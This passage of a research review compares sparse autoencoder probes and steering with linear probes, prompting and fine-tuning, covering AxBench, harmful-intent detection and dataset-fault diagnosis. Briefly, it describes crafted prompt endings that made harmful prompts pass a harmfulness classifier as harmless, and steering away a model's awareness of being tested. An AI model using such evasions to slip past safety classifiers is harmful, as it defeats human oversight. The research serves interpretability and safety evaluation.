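The reversal under label noise is harder to explain than the one under scarce data. The post used 100 latents from the million-latent dictionary, while the paper used 128 latents from a dictionary of about 16,000, penalized the weights differently, and included nearly twice as many datasets. Any of these changes could have contributed. The paper's overall result held in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, where SAE probes again brought no average improvement, although they did well on a few datasets. The team also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes on the later designs scored slightly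 higher on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Why pooling helped SAE probes

The probes in those experiments used only the last token. Anthropic's favourable results had depended on max-pooling, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested that separately.

An SAE encoder produces a value for every latent at every token. If a prompt mentions an aerosol in its first sentence, a latent for aerosols may be active on that word and inactive by the end, where a last-token probe would miss it. Max-pooling records the highest value the latent reached in the whole prompt:

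$$c_k^{\max} = \max_t\, c_{k,t}$$

Max-pooling works because latent values are never negative and are usually zero, so a high maximum means that whatever the latent responds to appeared somewhere in the prompt. Bricken and colleagues estimate that max-pooling gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active latents per prompt as using only the last token does.

They had also applied max-pooling to the raw activations, but this can discard information that max-pooling the latents keeps. A single raw entry usually has no meaning of its own, and the largest values of different entries can come from different tokens. Suppose that activations have two entries and a concept is present when the first exceeds the second. Text A has two tokens with activations $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the concept is present at its first token. Text B has tokens $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, so the concept is absent.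 Max-pooling turns both texts into $(1, 1)$, and no classifier can then separate them. A latent that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at each token has a maximum of 2 on text A and 0 on text B.

The SAE probe succeeds in this example because the encoder looks for a direction at each token *before* anything is pooled. A raw probe can do the same if it scores each token first and combines the scores afterwards. Kantamneni and colleagues built such a baseline, an *attention-pooled probe*, which learns two vectors $q$ and $v$ from the labels:

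$$p = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{\,q \cdot x_s}}$$

The vector $v$ scores each token for evidence of the label, and $q$ determines the token's weight. With $v = (1, -1)$ and $q = (2, -2)$, almost all the weight in text A falls on the first token. The result is 1.99 for text A and 0 for text B, so the probe can separate the two texts using raw activations. It needs only about twice as many parameters as an ordinary linear probe. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier.

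On a random sample of the datasets, last-token SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 2.2% of the time, and max-pooled SAE probes beat the same baselines 19.6% of the time. When the researchers added the attention-pooled probe to the baselines, and used validation data to choose between pooled and last-token versions for both the SAE probes and the baselines, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

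These percentages rest on few cases. Kantamneni and colleagues describe the sample as 60 datasets, but their table of results lists 46, and the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The attention-pooled baseline therefore removed about five wins. On 21 of the 46 datasets, logistic regression on the last token had an AUROC of at least 0.99, which left almost no room for improvement and kept all three percentages low. The final comparison also used attention pooling only for the raw activations, while the latents still had max-pooling. It shows that most of the apparent advantage of pooled latents disappears once a probe on raw activations can use the whole text, but it does not test how latents would perform with attention pooling.

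### Finding faults in datasets

Readable latents can also help researchers notice faults in a dataset. Bricken and colleagues found that their classifier used a latent for academic formatting, such as a request for 2,000 words with italic headers, to predict that a prompt was harmless. In their synthetic training data, such requests occurred mostly in harmless prompts. Subhash and Josh thought this kind of diagnosis was the most interesting use of SAE probes, and described two cases.

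The first was a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two with an AUROC of about 0.8, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a probe on the last token could do well without detecting anything about style. The researchers had to look at the text on which the latent was active to discover this, because its automated description, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", didn't mention punctuation.

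For the paper, the researchers looked for the same fault in the baseline. They ran the trained logistic regression over about 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and listed the tokens it scored highest. Most were punctuation marks, which suggested that the baseline had the fault too.

The second case was CoLA, a widely used set of sentences that linguists marked as grammatical or not. A latent with an AUROC of 0.76 seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of its apparent mistakes were on sentences whose labels looked wrong, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco," which was marked as grammatical. The researchers had three language models classify 1,000 of the sentences and treated the majority answer as correct. By that standard, 25% of the labels were wrong, compared with the 13% disagreement that CoLA's creators had found with a panel of native speakers. The estimate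 is uncertain because the models' answers changed with the wording of the prompt.

Plain logistic regression could find the labelling errors here too. Among the sentences labelled grammatical that it most confidently classified as ungrammatical, most were truly ungrammatical, including the tobacco sentence. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent agreed with the corrected labels considerably more often than logistic regression did, but all the classifiers were about equally accurate on the corrected labels as a whole. The latent was better at resisting wrong labels, but this was offset by its being worse at learning from correct ones. If a quarter of the sentences are mislabelled, for example, a latent that gains three points on them must lose one point on the rest for overall accuracy to be equal.

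In both cases the researchers first found the fault through a latent, then checked whether a baseline could find it. Someone who doesn't know that a fault exists might not think of running a probe over millions of tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues grant that SAEs have a practical advantage, because public tools for browsing latents already exist. They also see a theoretical advantage, because an SAE probe breaks down into several patterns that a person can inspect separately, while a single ordinary probe picks out one broad pattern.

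Anthropic's notes compare the two approaches directly. The team wrote three endings that activated the academic-formatting latent and attached each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the latent classifier and the raw one classified almost all 900 prompts as harmless. Endings based on the raw activations, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", were far less effective. But the researchers found these endings by looking at text that activated individual raw entries with large weights, and single entries are hard to interpret. Running the whole probe over a large body of text, as Kantamneni and colleagues later did, would have been a stronger baseline.

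### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar project on one practical task, recognising when a user asks a chat model for something harmful. They expected a probe on a few latents to ignore incidental patterns in the training data and so remain more accurate on new kinds of prompt. To test this, they trained on some jailbreaks (wordings meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request) and tested on others. They also included harmless tasks that involved harmful text, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the test set with new kinds of prompt had 3,850.

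A linear probe on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted test set. The best single latent did much worse. Probes on five or more latents came close to the raw probe on familiar kinds of prompt but lost more accuracy than it did on new kinds, the opposite of what the team had expected.

The public SAEs for this model had not been trained on its conversations, so the researchers trained them further on chat data to give them a fair chance. This closed only about half the gap. They also fitted a linear probe to the activation that the SAE reconstructs from *all* its latents. On the shifted test set, this probe's AUROC was 0.048 lower than that of a probe on the original activation, or 0.039 lower when the SAE had been trained further. The SAE had therefore discarded relevant information, so choosing too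 few latents can't explain the whole loss.

Max-pooling made little difference, although it had mattered a great deal in Anthropic's experiments. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model had already collected information about the request at the token that ends the user's turn. If so, the benefit of pooling depends on where in a text a model stores the relevant information, which may explain why the benefit varied so much between studies.

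The raw probe scored 0.999, so the SAE probes could at best have tied. They were unnecessary for this task, but a harder test would have given better evidence of whether SAE probes can ever outperform raw ones. The researchers had also used latents to clean the data. They noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. The raw probe benefited from that cleaning and might have done worse on new prompts without it.

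Smith and colleagues are unsure how much to conclude, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have failed to learn the right ones. These findings, together with other groups' negative results on probing, unlearning and steering, led the team to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They say the probing results alone would not have led to that decision. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour.

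### The result of Gallifant and colleagues

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a positive result in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, which appeared in the same month as the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. They used public dictionaries for three Gemma 2 models to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic messages in several languages. For each text, they summed each latent's values over all the tokens and set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. They trained a logistic regression on these values for all the latents, up to 131,000 of them, and compared it with a probe on the last token's raw activation and a regression on weighted word counts.

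On multilingual toxicity, classifiers using the latents had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, and the raw probe had scores of 0.80 to 0.85. (F1 combines the share of flagged messages that are toxic with the share of toxic messages that the classifier flags.) When Gallifant and colleagues kept only the 10 to 50 latents with the largest gap between classes, the score fell to between 0.75 and 0.80, below the raw probe. They agree with Kantamneni and colleagues on that point but disagree about classifiers that use all the latents.

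The SAE classifier could use the whole text, while the raw probe could use only its last token, an imbalance that attention pooling corrects. Kantamneni and colleagues had also run a comparison with that imbalance, and their max-pooled SAE probes won on only 9 of 46 datasets, so something else must have differed. They tried converting the pooled latents to zeros and ones with the same threshold, which made their SAE probes worse, but they did not repeat the summing or use every latent. The tasks and metrics also differed. F1, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold for flagging a message, so a probe that ranks messages well can still have a low F1 score.

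Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed both studies in October 2026, agree. They consider it inaccurate to attribute the disagreement to one study using pooling and the other not, because the studies also differed in their choice of latents, classifier and baseline. Testing an attention-pooled probe on the toxicity data would help settle the matter, because it would replace only the weakest part of the comparison.

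The size of the SAE classifier's lead also depends on whether one compares peak or average scores. In tests that included transfer from one language to another, Gallifant and colleagues found that the full set of latents had the highest peak scores, but its scores varied more and were lower on average than those of the small selections. A company that can test every language and layer before choosing might prefer the full set, but one that has to rely on a single configuration has reason to prefer a small selection.

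### Newer dictionaries

Later work has not restored the advantage for SAE probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* left open whether better dictionaries would change the result or whether even a dictionary of a model's true features would help only slightly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) bears on both possibilities because it uses artificial activations built from known features. Each label corresponds to exactly one feature, which is when a good latent should do best. The strongest SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the activations, trained with labels for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, reached 0.974. At least on artificial data, the labels can't explain this gap, so part of it comes from dictionaries that recover features imperfectly.

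*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a new training method with the usual one on 113 labelled tasks. The two resulting dictionaries had nearly the same sparsity and reconstruction error, and probes on one, two or five latents did no better with the new method. The comparison used a single pair of dictionaries for a model with 160 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

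*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) revisits scarce data, one of the settings in which the first post had favoured SAE probes. It compares linear, SAE and attention probes. It combines the tokens of a text before applying the linear or SAE probe, so that both can use more than the last token.

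## Steering: prompts, fine-tuning and sparse autoencoders under one protocol

Steering competes with every other method that changes what a model writes, a broader set than the classifiers a probe competes with. Most people who want a model to write differently use a *prompt*, which is text added to the model's input, or *fine-tuning*, which trains the model's weights further on examples. Earlier steering benchmarks covered only a few methods on small tasks. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on hundreds of concepts with one scoring procedure. Prompting had the highest average score, and SAEs scored less than a fifth as much. Two later papers argue that the benchmark used the wrong latents for steering.

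### How AxBench works

The benchmark steers the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, each at two layers. For each layer, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automated descriptions of SAE latents. The latents come from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for these models. Typical descriptions are "References to rental services and associated equipment" and "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts". Each concept is the description of a latent, so it already has a latent that should represent it.

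The other steering methods and the fine-tuning methods learn each concept from 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote half of them by answering ordinary instructions and working the concept into each answer. The other half are Gemma's own answers, without the concept. Difference-in-means uses both halves. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them, uses only the answers with the concept.

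Wu and colleagues also introduce their own method, *ReFT-r1*, which learns one direction $w$ per concept for both detection and steering. The detection value at each token is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$. During training, the method adds $w$ to the activations in proportion to the largest detection values in the text, and adjusts $w$ to make the model more likely to write answers that contain the concept.

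To test steering, the researchers drew ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests. They generated an answer of up to 128 tokens for each instruction at each of 14 steering strengths, then used five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to score it. Prompting has no strength to choose, so they generated only one answer per instruction for it.

### Scoring with a harmonic mean

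GPT-4o-mini also serves as the judge. It rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well the answer includes the concept ($c$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($r$), and how fluent it is ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0.

In one of the published examples, the task is to explain natural selection, and the concept to steer toward is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". The prompted answer was rated 1 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency, so its score is 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. The SAE-steered answer described natural selection as though it were a successful party, with participants and highlights. It was rated 1, 1 and 2, so its score is 3/(1 + 1 + ½) = 1.2.

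An ordinary average would not have distinguished steering badly from not steering at all. The SAE's ratings average 1.33. A fluent, relevant answer without the concept would be rated 0, 2 and 2, which also averages 1.33. Under the harmonic mean, that unsteered answer scores 0.

The ratings are whole numbers, so every answer scores either 0 or between 1 and 2. SAEs averaged 0.165, so only between 8% and 17% of their answers scored above zero. A low average therefore mostly reflects how often a method fails completely.

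### Steering and detection results

Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect its concept in new text, using about 72 examples per concept. The scores below are averages over the two models and their layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
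| SAE, latent from Neuronpedia | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag-of-words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Prompting won even though it was tuned less than the steering methods. Each steering method's strength was selected from 14 values for every concept, while prompting used a single prompt that nobody revised after seeing Gemma's answers. Tuning the prompt would probably have increased prompting's lead.

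Prompting's lead depends on the model. On the smaller Gemma, prompting scored 0.70 and 0.73 on the two sets of concepts, and LoReFT, another light fine-tuning method, scored about the same. On the larger Gemma, prompting scored about 1.07 and LoReFT 0.77.

In the detection test, the prompting baseline is GPT-4o-mini rating the text, so it does not involve Gemma. Bag-of-words is a logistic regression on word counts and uses no language model. Its AUROC of 0.914 shows that vocabulary alone is enough to identify most of the concepts, even though the researchers included negative examples that use an ambiguous word in an unrelated sense. The task is therefore too easy to reveal much about the differences between the best methods. The latents from Neuronpedia were nonetheless poor detectors, since counting words worked much better.

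The linear probe was among the best detectors but scored only 0.098 at steering, below the SAE. As in the toy model with three activation entries, a probe can read a direction that the model does not use.

### How well AxBench tuned the SAEs

The researchers suspected that the Neuronpedia latents were not the best available, so for each concept they also computed every latent's AUROC on the labeled training examples and kept the latent with the highest. Average detection AUROC on the test examples rose from 0.695 to 0.917.

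So for many concepts, the dictionary already contained a latent that detected the concept much better than the one whose description had supplied it. Wu and colleagues say the SAEs did poorly partly because Neuronpedia's descriptions lean towards individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

Taking the concepts from an SAE's own list helps SAEs only if the descriptions are right. Suppose a latent responds to the word "root" in gardening advice but is described as mathematical. GPT-4o-mini writes training examples about mathematical roots, and difference-in-means learns from those. The SAE steers towards gardening, so the judge gives it 0 for the concept. A wrong description therefore lowers the SAE's score without making the task harder for the other methods.

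Yet choosing latents with labels did not improve the steering score, which went from 0.165 to 0.157. This may be because the labels were used to pick the latent that best detects a concept, which may not be the latent that makes a model write about it.

The smaller model was also at a disadvantage because no SAEs existed for its chat version when the researchers ran the benchmark. They used dictionaries trained on the base model, which had not been trained on instructions. Smith and colleagues had found that further training on chat data recovered about half of what SAE probes lost in classification, so the mismatch could matter. But it can't explain the whole steering result. The larger model's dictionaries were trained on its chat version, and the SAE scored 0.191 and 0.140 there, against 0.177 and 0.151 on the smaller model.

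Wu and colleagues also tried other ways of editing the activations, including *clamping*, the method Anthropic's researchers usually use. Clamping sets a latent's activation value to a chosen number, whereas AxBench's main method adds the latent's direction to the activation. Clamping scored 0.088 on average, about half as much as adding.

Some methods other than the SAEs were also imperfectly tuned. For methods that could do both tasks, the researchers chose training settings, such as the learning rate, by how well the method detected ten concepts. Success at detection had little to do with success at steering, so the linear probe and ReFT-r1 might both have scored higher on steering with settings chosen for it.

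### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench steered with latents that mostly respond to the input text. They distinguish *input features*, which activate on patterns in the text, from *output features*, which change the words the model produces. Neuronpedia's descriptions are based on the passages that activate a latent, so they may contain little information about its effect on the output.

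To find output features, the researchers first work out which tokens a latent's direction promotes. A language model ends with a matrix that turns its last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applying that matrix to the latent's direction gives a score for every token too, and the researchers keep the top 20. They then give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplify the latent strongly. Among the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest as its next word. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they compute

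$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

For a top-ranked token the bracket is almost 1, so the *output score* $S_{\text{out}}$ is close to the probability that the model assigns to one of the latent's own words when the latent is amplified. Computing the score takes one run of the model and no examples of the concept.

One latent in an early layer of the smaller Gemma responds to the word "primary". Its output score is 0.000005, and steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent for hair in a late layer has an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength made the model describe a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Output features are mostly in later layers, and few latents score highly as both input and output features.

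When Arad and colleagues discarded latents with low output scores, the remaining ones put their promoted tokens into generated text about twice as often. Discarding the same number at random made no difference. But the filter and the measure use the same 20 tokens, so some improvement was almost certain. Their results on AxBench are better evidence because the judge there rates the described concept. They used the larger Gemma, and copied the scores of all the rival methods from Wu and colleagues:

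| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it appeared before they applied any filter. At layer 31, rerunning the SAE without a filter accounted for 0.247 of the 0.330 gain in score. At layer 20, the filter accounted for more of the gain, 0.253 out of 0.355. Something else in their set-up must also have helped. One possible cause is the edit itself, since they raise a latent in proportion to the strongest latent on the prompt and then decode the whole list of latents, whereas AxBench adds a single direction. If a change of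 that sort nearly tripled the score at layer 31, SAEs could do much better than the original benchmark results showed.

The filter also drops concepts from the SAE's average when their latents fail it, while the scores copied for the other methods still cover all 500 concepts. Even a threshold of 0.01, a tenth of the one in the table, removed about 60% of the latents in their wider sample. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method, particularly if they correspond to a few specific words, as hair does. Rescoring LoRA and difference-in-means on those concepts would show how much of the gain comes from better latents rather than easier concepts.

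The filter is useful to someone browsing a dictionary for latents that steer well, who loses almost nothing by discarding the rest. It doesn't help a user who needs to steer towards a particular concept if the only latent for that concept fails the filter.

Choosing latents is still difficult when steering with several at once. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking latents by their importance to a task and steered with the top $k$. With every ranking, adding latents beyond some point had little effect or pushed the output the wrong way.

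### Relabelling latents with Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replace Neuronpedia's descriptions with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For every latent and tag, they predict that a post has the tag if the latent is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They score these predictions against the real tags with a version of F1 adjusted so that rare and common tags are comparable.

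For each forum, the researchers discard tags with few posts and latents with very low output scores, then keep the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag. They steer the larger Gemma at layers 17 and 32 by clamping the latent. On several of the 11 forums, the average AxBench score is about the same as LoRA's.

They took some care to avoid overfitting, developing the method on layer 32 and seven of the forums and keeping layer 17 and the other four forums for testing. But the comparison with LoRA has a serious gap, because they did not rerun LoRA on the new concepts. Its score comes from Wu and colleagues, who measured it on Neuronpedia's descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen ran only two baselines themselves, prompting and the SAE with its Neuronpedia labels.

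The new concepts seem easier to write about. Prompting also improved clearly on the Stack Exchange tags, and Jørgensen and Hansen think this may be because the tags are simpler. A model can mention "baseball" in an answer more naturally than "Layout attributes in a UI design context". LoRA might well have improved for the same reason, in which case the SAE would still be behind it.

Keeping the top 50 pairs makes the comparison more lopsided, because the SAE is tested on the concepts its latents match best, out of all the tags on a forum, while the LoRA score is an average over a random sample of concepts. Selecting the best matches is a reasonable way to show that some latents steer well, but it can't show that SAEs as a method steer as well as LoRA.

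The method also uses thousands of labelled posts, so it loses the SAE's main practical advantage of not needing labels. Researchers could use the same posts to compute a difference-in-means vector for each of the 50 chosen tags in each forum. Steering with these vectors, after tuning their strengths in the same way, would test with little compute whether the latents contribute anything beyond the labels.

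The two papers also give conflicting accounts of how AxBench tuned steering strength. Wu and colleagues state that they selected the strength independently for every concept in AxBench, and they plot the distribution of the selected strengths. They also multiplied each strength by the latent's maximum activation, so even a shared setting would have produced edits of different sizes. Jørgensen and Hansen, however, say that AxBench chose one strength for all latents, and they present their own choice of a separate strength for each latent as an improvement.

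The real differences in tuning are smaller. Jørgensen and Hansen try 20 strengths, compared with 14 in AxBench, and use 20 instructions per latent instead of 10. They divide the instructions into four parts, choose a strength on three and score it on the fourth, repeating this until each part has been used for scoring. Each choice is therefore based on 15 answers per strength, compared with five in AxBench.

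The extra answers could matter when most scores are zero. Suppose a latent's best steering strength succeeds on 20% of instructions. With five instructions, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing on all of them, and the researcher would then overlook it. With 15, the chance is under 4%. Scoring on separate instructions prevents an inflated result in both cases, but it doesn't recover the performance lost by choosing the wrong strength.

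Even so, better tuning probably isn't the main reason for the high scores. Steering with 100 random latents under their Neuronpedia labels gave results close to those in AxBench. Latents selected by the new method steered better than random ones, even under their old Neuronpedia labels. Removing Arad and colleagues' output-score filter made only a modest difference. Selecting latents that closely match some human label therefore seems to help more than the filter does in this setting.

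Steering scored almost as high as prompting on the concept rating, and most of the gap between them was in relevance and fluency. With a latent for China amplified, the model answered a request for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept and 0 for relevance. A latent for alcohol worked better. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and then advised the user to drink responsibly.

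Jørgensen and Hansen make a narrower claim in the text than in their title, which says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". They call their work a partial rebuttal and concede that steering is still not fully competitive with prompting, the simplest baseline in the benchmark. They also failed to steer a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, well with its public SAEs. Their results make it hard to argue that SAE latents are generally useless for steering, but they don't show an advantage over any method that had the same labels and concepts.

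Both replies rely on AxBench's judge, which has faults too. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that clearly contained the concept but that the judge had given a concept rating of 0. One was a code example whose comments had switched to Spanish when the latent's label was "spain". They also compared the judge with a group of Danish students and saw no clear bias towards one steering method, though the group was too small to rule one out.

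### How much depends on the prompt

For AxBench, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to write a prompt for each concept, rather than using a *default prompt*, which would paste in the concept's description and ask the model to mention it. They specified that Gemma should refer to the concept even where it seemed out of place, and allowed the prompt to include examples. The prompt for positive sentiments included suggestions to mention the joy of a sunny day in an answer about the weather and to describe enjoyable teamwork in one about work.

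These prompts are a stronger baseline because they restate an awkward description in a form the model can act on, and they specify what to do when the concept is unrelated to the request. The two are very often unrelated in AxBench, because the researchers drew the instructions without regard to the concept. Given only the description, a chat model might reasonably leave out an unrelated concept. Wu and colleagues give no score for a default prompt, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

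A study of sentiment classification by Li and colleagues (2026) shows how large the effect of wording can be. They asked the smaller Gemma to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using four prompt templates, and then repeated the test while amplifying parts of the network that they had linked to sentiment. Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalysed the published F1 scores:

| Template | Without steering | With steering | Gain |
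|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.29 | 82.48 | 37.19 |
| 2 | 68.53 | 83.52 | 14.99 |
| 3 | 80.33 | 86.61 | 6.28 |
| 4 | 86.43 | 89.39 | 2.96 |

A paper that used only the first template could have reported a 37-point gain from steering. But switching to the fourth template raises F1 by 41 points without steering, and the unsteered model with the fourth template does better than the steered model with the first or second.

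The gains must shrink somewhat as the baseline approaches 100, but they shrink faster than this ceiling requires. Steering closes 68% of the distance to a perfect score under the first template and 22% under the fourth, so it may partly be making up for unclear instructions. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the cause can't be isolated from the data, and the scores are averages of three runs with no measure of their spread. The gain is positive under every template, though, so someone who already has the best prompt might still want the extra three points.

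The wording of the prompt also matters for the clearest result in favour of steering over prompting. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language when the question is in another. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the target language and their relevance to the question. On the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, difference-in-means scored 84.5 and an SAE method scored 42.3. Adding a short instruction such as "Respond in German" scored 67.7 when the instruction was in English and 67.3 when in the target language.

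These are default prompts, and they failed badly when the target was English. Both baselines use the same prompt in that case, and both scored 7.1. For example, a Russian question followed by "Respond in English" received a Russian answer. A longer instruction, or one placed before the question, might have worked, but the benchmark includes neither. The researchers did tune the steering methods, sweeping over layers and strengths and reporting the best configuration of each.

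English is too small a part of the benchmark for the failure there to account for the whole gap. Averaged over the 32 languages, the better of the two prompts in each language scores 69.9, compared with 81.9 for difference-in-means. (The published averages are slightly higher than these plain means.) Difference-in-means also failed in some languages, mostly those with less text available for training. In Maltese it scored 15.6, while the better prompt scored 68.7. These results suggest that steering beats a short, fixed instruction in most languages. It is still unknown whether steering would beat a prompt written as carefully as AxBench's.

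The comparison between difference-in-means and the SAE doesn't involve prompts, but it has a tuning problem too. The SAE method in *CLaS-Bench* computes difference-in-means over the latents' activation values and converts the result back into an edit of the activation, so it doesn't depend on picking one good latent. It worked best at layer 25 with a strength of 15. Layer 25 was the last of only five layers with a public SAE, and 15 was the highest strength tried, so a better setting may lie outside the range tested. The SAEs may also have seen little text in some of the languages. These limits could account for part of the 42-point gap, but probably not all of it, since the SAE was behind in all 32 languages.

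### Whether prompting is a fair rival

Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting "can seem unfair" as a baseline because developers trained these models to follow instructions. AxBench's results are consistent with that explanation. The average score for prompting rose from 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Prompting benefits from a great deal of earlier work that tuning budgets don't include, and Dodge and colleagues made a similar point about popular models.

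How much this matters depends on what the comparison is meant to show. A company that wants its chatbot to mention a product gains nothing by ignoring the model's ability to follow instructions, so prompting is the right baseline for its purposes. AxBench's requirement that answers stay relevant and fluent is also appropriate there. It penalizes steering, which Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe as "controlled damage" to the model, but users would care about that damage.

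If the question is whether SAE latents correspond to concepts that the model uses, losing to a prompt is weak evidence against them. A prompt can draw on everything the model has learned, while steering adds one vector at one layer. A better baseline is another vector at the same layer, with the same search over strengths. Difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 both fit that description, and both averaged higher than the SAE in AxBench. Setting aside the prompt comparison, which is the most lopsided, therefore doesn't put SAEs ahead. But difference-in-means only narrowly beat the SAE at the later layer of the larger model (0.158 against 0.140), and the reruns by Arad and colleagues suggest that a better set-up could reverse that result.

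The two methods can also work together. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains activation edits to mimic the effect of a prompt, so the model's ability to follow instructions helps train the steering method. It tests the edits both alone and combined with a prompt.

AxBench leaves out the situations in which a prompt would be most likely to fail. Wu and colleagues note that users can get around prompts with jailbreaks, but none of their tests has a user trying to undo the steering. A base model may not follow instructions at all. Some properties are also hard to change by asking. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested from Claude Sonnet 4.5. An instruction to ignore the possibility of a test would have raised the subject they wanted to suppress. Steering could be useful in such cases even if it never matched prompting at adding a topic to an answer, but showing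 that would still require a comparison with other vectors, including difference-in-means.

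## Random and uninformed controls: tests that are too easy

The studies of classification and steering compared SAEs with rival methods, whereas a *random control* compares a method with a version of itself in which random values replace the learned parts. If the random version scores nearly as well, the test gives no reason to credit the learning. An *uninformed control* keeps the method unchanged but withholds the information that the test is meant to be about. The word-count classifier in AxBench, which had an AUROC of 0.914, was in effect an uninformed control because it received no activations.

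The idea entered interpretability research with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which tested methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a classifier's decision. Some produced much the same highlights after the researchers replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones.

Most metrics give some credit for guessing, which can make a control look closer to the trained method than it is. If $T$ is the trained method's score, $R$ the control's and $c$ the score from guessing, the control reproduces a share

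$$q = \frac{R - c}{T - c}$$

of what the trained method achieves beyond guessing. With two equally common answers $c$ is 0.5, so a control at 0.70 reproduces 80% of the above-chance score of a trained method at 0.75.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three controls, each of which restricts either the encoder, which determines when each latent is active, or the decoder, which holds the directions $f_k$:

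| Control | Random part | What training can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Every latent's direction | The encoder |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Every latent's starting direction | The encoder, and each direction as long as it stays close to its start |
| Frozen encoder | The vectors that determine when each latent is active | The activation threshold and the directions |

"Close" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Whenever a training step moves a direction too far, the researchers project it back.

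Each dictionary had 73,728 latents and was trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with the same data and settings. In the main comparisons, about 160 latents were active at a time. The interpretability test had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 latents and a second copy use each description to predict which of 100 passages activated the latent (half did). Sparse probing fits a classifier to the one or five latents that best separate examples by a concept such as sentiment or profession.

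Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without disturbing others. Researchers copy some of the latent values for "Tokyo" into a sentence about Paris. If the edit works, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others.

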